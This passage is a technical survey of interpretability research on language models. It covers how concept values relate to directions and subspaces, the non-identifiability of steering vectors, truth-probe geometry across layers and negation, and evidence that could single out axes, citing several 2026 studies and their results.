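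When *K* values span fewer than *K* − 1 dimensions, some equation of this kind links several of them. Values outside the equation can still have their own directions. For example, if three values lie on a line and a fourth lies off it, the fourth can change separately.

Class means in real models nearly always span the full *K* − 1 dimensions, however, so the equation holds only approximately. Let us raise corners 1 and 3 by *h* along a third coordinate *z* and lower corners 2 and 4 by *h*. The score

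(1 + *x* + *y* + *z*/*h*) / 4

is now exactly 1 for value 3 and 0 for the others. If *h* is 1, the corners form a regular tetrahedron, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction gives the score an error of 0.09. If *h* is 0.1, the error is 0.50, which is half the gap between value 3 and the rest. The third component then holds only 0.5 per cent of the variance, so most researchers would report two dimensions. Distinctness is therefore a matter of degree. When a variable has a low effective rank, each value may still have a separate reading vector, but noise makes it nearly useless.

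### Whole variables, regions and steering

One objection is that the concept is the whole variable. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a variable, such as gender or profession, and looks for a subspace for each concept. On this definition, order of mention is a concept whose subspace is a plane, and "third" is one of its values. This seems right for indices and days. It is less natural for categories, because "mammal" is a value of "kind of animal" but most people would also call it a concept. The definition also doesn't make it possible to erase "third" and leave "second" intact.

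Another objection is that values may correspond to regions instead of directions. A plane can contain any number of regions. Each corner of the square has its own quadrant, which a feed-forward network could detect. Regions probably best describe the days of the week, given Gupta and colleagues' evidence for seven separate states around a circle. But the step needed to reach a region depends on the starting point. Reaching corner 3 exactly takes (2, 2) from corner 1, (0, 2) from corner 2 and (2, 0) from corner 4. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) proposes a combination of regions and directions for truth in reasoning texts, in which activations form clusters and each cluster has a local direction.

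A more practical objection is that steering works even when values share dimensions. In the square, adding (2, 2) makes the model choose 3 whichever corner the activation starts from. Starting from corner 2, the activation moves to (3, 1), well outside the square. There, 3 scores 4 and 2 scores 2, so 3 leads by the same margin as at its own corner. But the edit doesn't isolate value 3, because it makes 2 and 4 more likely relative to 1.

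Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, 2026) make a similar point about concepts that vary independently. Three such concepts can't all have perpendicular directions in a plane, so steering one affects the others. They argue that this overlap explains why a steering vector works on some texts and not on others, and their tests with 100 concepts fit this explanation. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that the model uses a subspace, but poor evidence that a concept has its own direction.

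### Two classes always give one direction

Any comparison of two class means yields exactly one difference vector, so it can't show how many dimensions a concept takes.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured how much a mean-difference vector can leave out. The researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. They computed the mean difference between the vectors it often detected and those it rarely detected. For the often detected concepts, replacing the component along this difference with one from the rarely detected group lowered the detection rate from 66 to 39 per cent. Keeping that component and replacing everything else lowered the rate to 44 per cent, so the rest of the vector mattered almost as much. The model also sometimes detected both a vector and its exact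 opposite, which could not happen if detection depended on a threshold along a single direction.

The best-studied case is truth. Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They model an activation as

*a* = *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

Here *μ* is the average for the topic and sentence type, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The step from false to true is then 2(*t*_G + *t*_P) for affirmative statements and 2(*t*_G − *t*_P) for negated ones. Affirmative statements alone determine only the sum of the two directions. Adding negated statements separates the *general* truth direction *t*_G from the *polarity-sensitive* direction *t*_P, along which true and false statements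 swap sides when negated.

In Llama 3 8B, the first PCA component held about 60 per cent of the truth-related variance for affirmative statements. With negations included, it took two components to exceed 60 per cent. If we average over topics, there can be at most two components, because each type of sentence contributes one difference between true and false statements. There is stronger evidence for two dimensions in that adding statements with "and" and "or" raised this maximum to four without producing a substantial third component. But true and false statements about cities remained separable after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, so some of the information is specific to a topic.

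Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same reversal in Qwen2.5 1.5B. An affirmative truth direction scored 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking of true above false, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. A second dimension gave no improvement when all the statements were affirmative. The choice of token also affected the apparent dimension. Without the final full stop, the last token was the answer word itself, and one direction did almost as well as a full probe in six models because it tracked the identity of that word rather than any judgement about truth.

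The number of directions also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions throughout Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each explained about 33 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the computation rather than a fixed property of truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA 2 13B, where the truth directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, perpendicular later and finally aligned.

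Models may need additional directions for other kinds of question. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions for correct answers across three question sets and finds them nearly perpendicular in Qwen and Llama, with cosines below 0.16. It concludes that the models have separate dimensions for different kinds of correctness. But two noisy estimates of the same direction would also be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

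Splitting the data can rule out the possibility that concept vectors differ only because of noise. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts twice, from separate halves of the stories about each one. Every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. The vectors therefore differ, but this does not make them linearly independent. The sides and diagonals of a square also point in different directions, yet they all lie in two dimensions.

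### Why the data may not fix the axes

Even when a subspace is well established, the data may not determine the directions within it. Rotating PLS components leaves their joint predictions unchanged, and edits along several different components all shifted the year of birth the model gave for Karl Popper. Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that learn a relation from examples. Under their conditions, the predictions determine the subspace, but any rotation of its axes fits equally well.

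Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the problem to steering. For small edits, the change in the output is approximately *Jv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *J* is the matrix of the model's derivatives. If there is some other vector *v*₀ with *Jv*₀ = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*

so infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and behaviour can't show which of them represents the concept. The proof requires that such a *v*₀ exist, and it must work for every prompt if the vectors are to be interchangeable in general. The paper estimates the size of the ignored space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, but it does not verify that the output ignores the directions in which they vary little.

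In the main experiment, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed trait scores, such as formality or politeness, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B. These changes may have been small because the vector was too short. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen's output scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering did.

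Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing *v* with a random vector of equal length changed the scores even more than adding a perpendicular vector did, but this mostly follows from geometry. The replacement moves the activation about 1.41 times as far, so we would expect adding the perpendicular vector to change the scores about 0.71 times as much. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, so geometry doesn't fully explain the Llama results.

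The experiments also compared mean-difference vectors with first PCA components. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with them produced scores that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that very different vectors steer equally well, or that neither had much effect on sentiment. The experiments show that broad trait scores are too coarse to identify a vector, which is a weaker result than the proof but still a good reason for caution.

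*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Linear structure is therefore not arbitrary under those conditions, but the theorem only concerns whether the structure exists. A researcher still needs other evidence to choose a particular vector.

### What could single out an axis

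Independent variation is one such kind of evidence. Suppose the four corners of the square are equally common. Knowing whether a value is on the left or the right then doesn't help predict whether it is at the top or the bottom, so its horizontal and vertical positions are statistically independent. Positions along the two diagonals are uncorrelated but not independent, because a corner at either end of one diagonal is always at the middle of the other. Independence is therefore a reason to use the sides as axes, whereas PCA can't distinguish them from the diagonals because the variance is equal in every direction. This method fails for a round Gaussian cloud, where every pair of perpendicular axes is independent, and for a continuous circle, where no pair is. It also can't give "second" and "third" separate axes, because no item is both.

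The model's own computations may also single out an axis. If one attention head responds only to left and right and another only to top and bottom, the model computes with those two axes rather than the diagonals. GPT-2's inhibition heads are a real example, since they signal to a later head mainly along single directions. The grid of entity and relation indices needs evidence of this kind because PLS used the labels to choose its axes. However, a head's weights identify a reading vector, and the matching step may point in a different direction. Angles inside a head don't help because, as Yao and colleagues show, stretching all the queries and compensating in the keys changes the angles between keys without changing the model's output.

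Testing candidate directions in new contexts can rule out some that fit the original data equally well. Bürger and colleagues could have described their plane with one truth direction for affirmative statements and one for negated statements. They preferred *t*_G and *t*_P because, for comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", true and false statements separate only along *t*_G.

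*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much of such transfer could be explained by wording alone. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on comparisons of numbers, classified Spanish translations with an accuracy of 0.97 in both the 13B and 70B models, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. The 13B probe had evidently learned something like "the first number is larger", which holds for true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements.

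A direction that passes one of these tests may still fail in another setting. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes generalise much less well when judging a statement requires several steps of counting or arithmetic. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), the direction for factual truth when the model was lying started roughly parallel to the one when it was answering honestly, but turned away from it in the middle layers.
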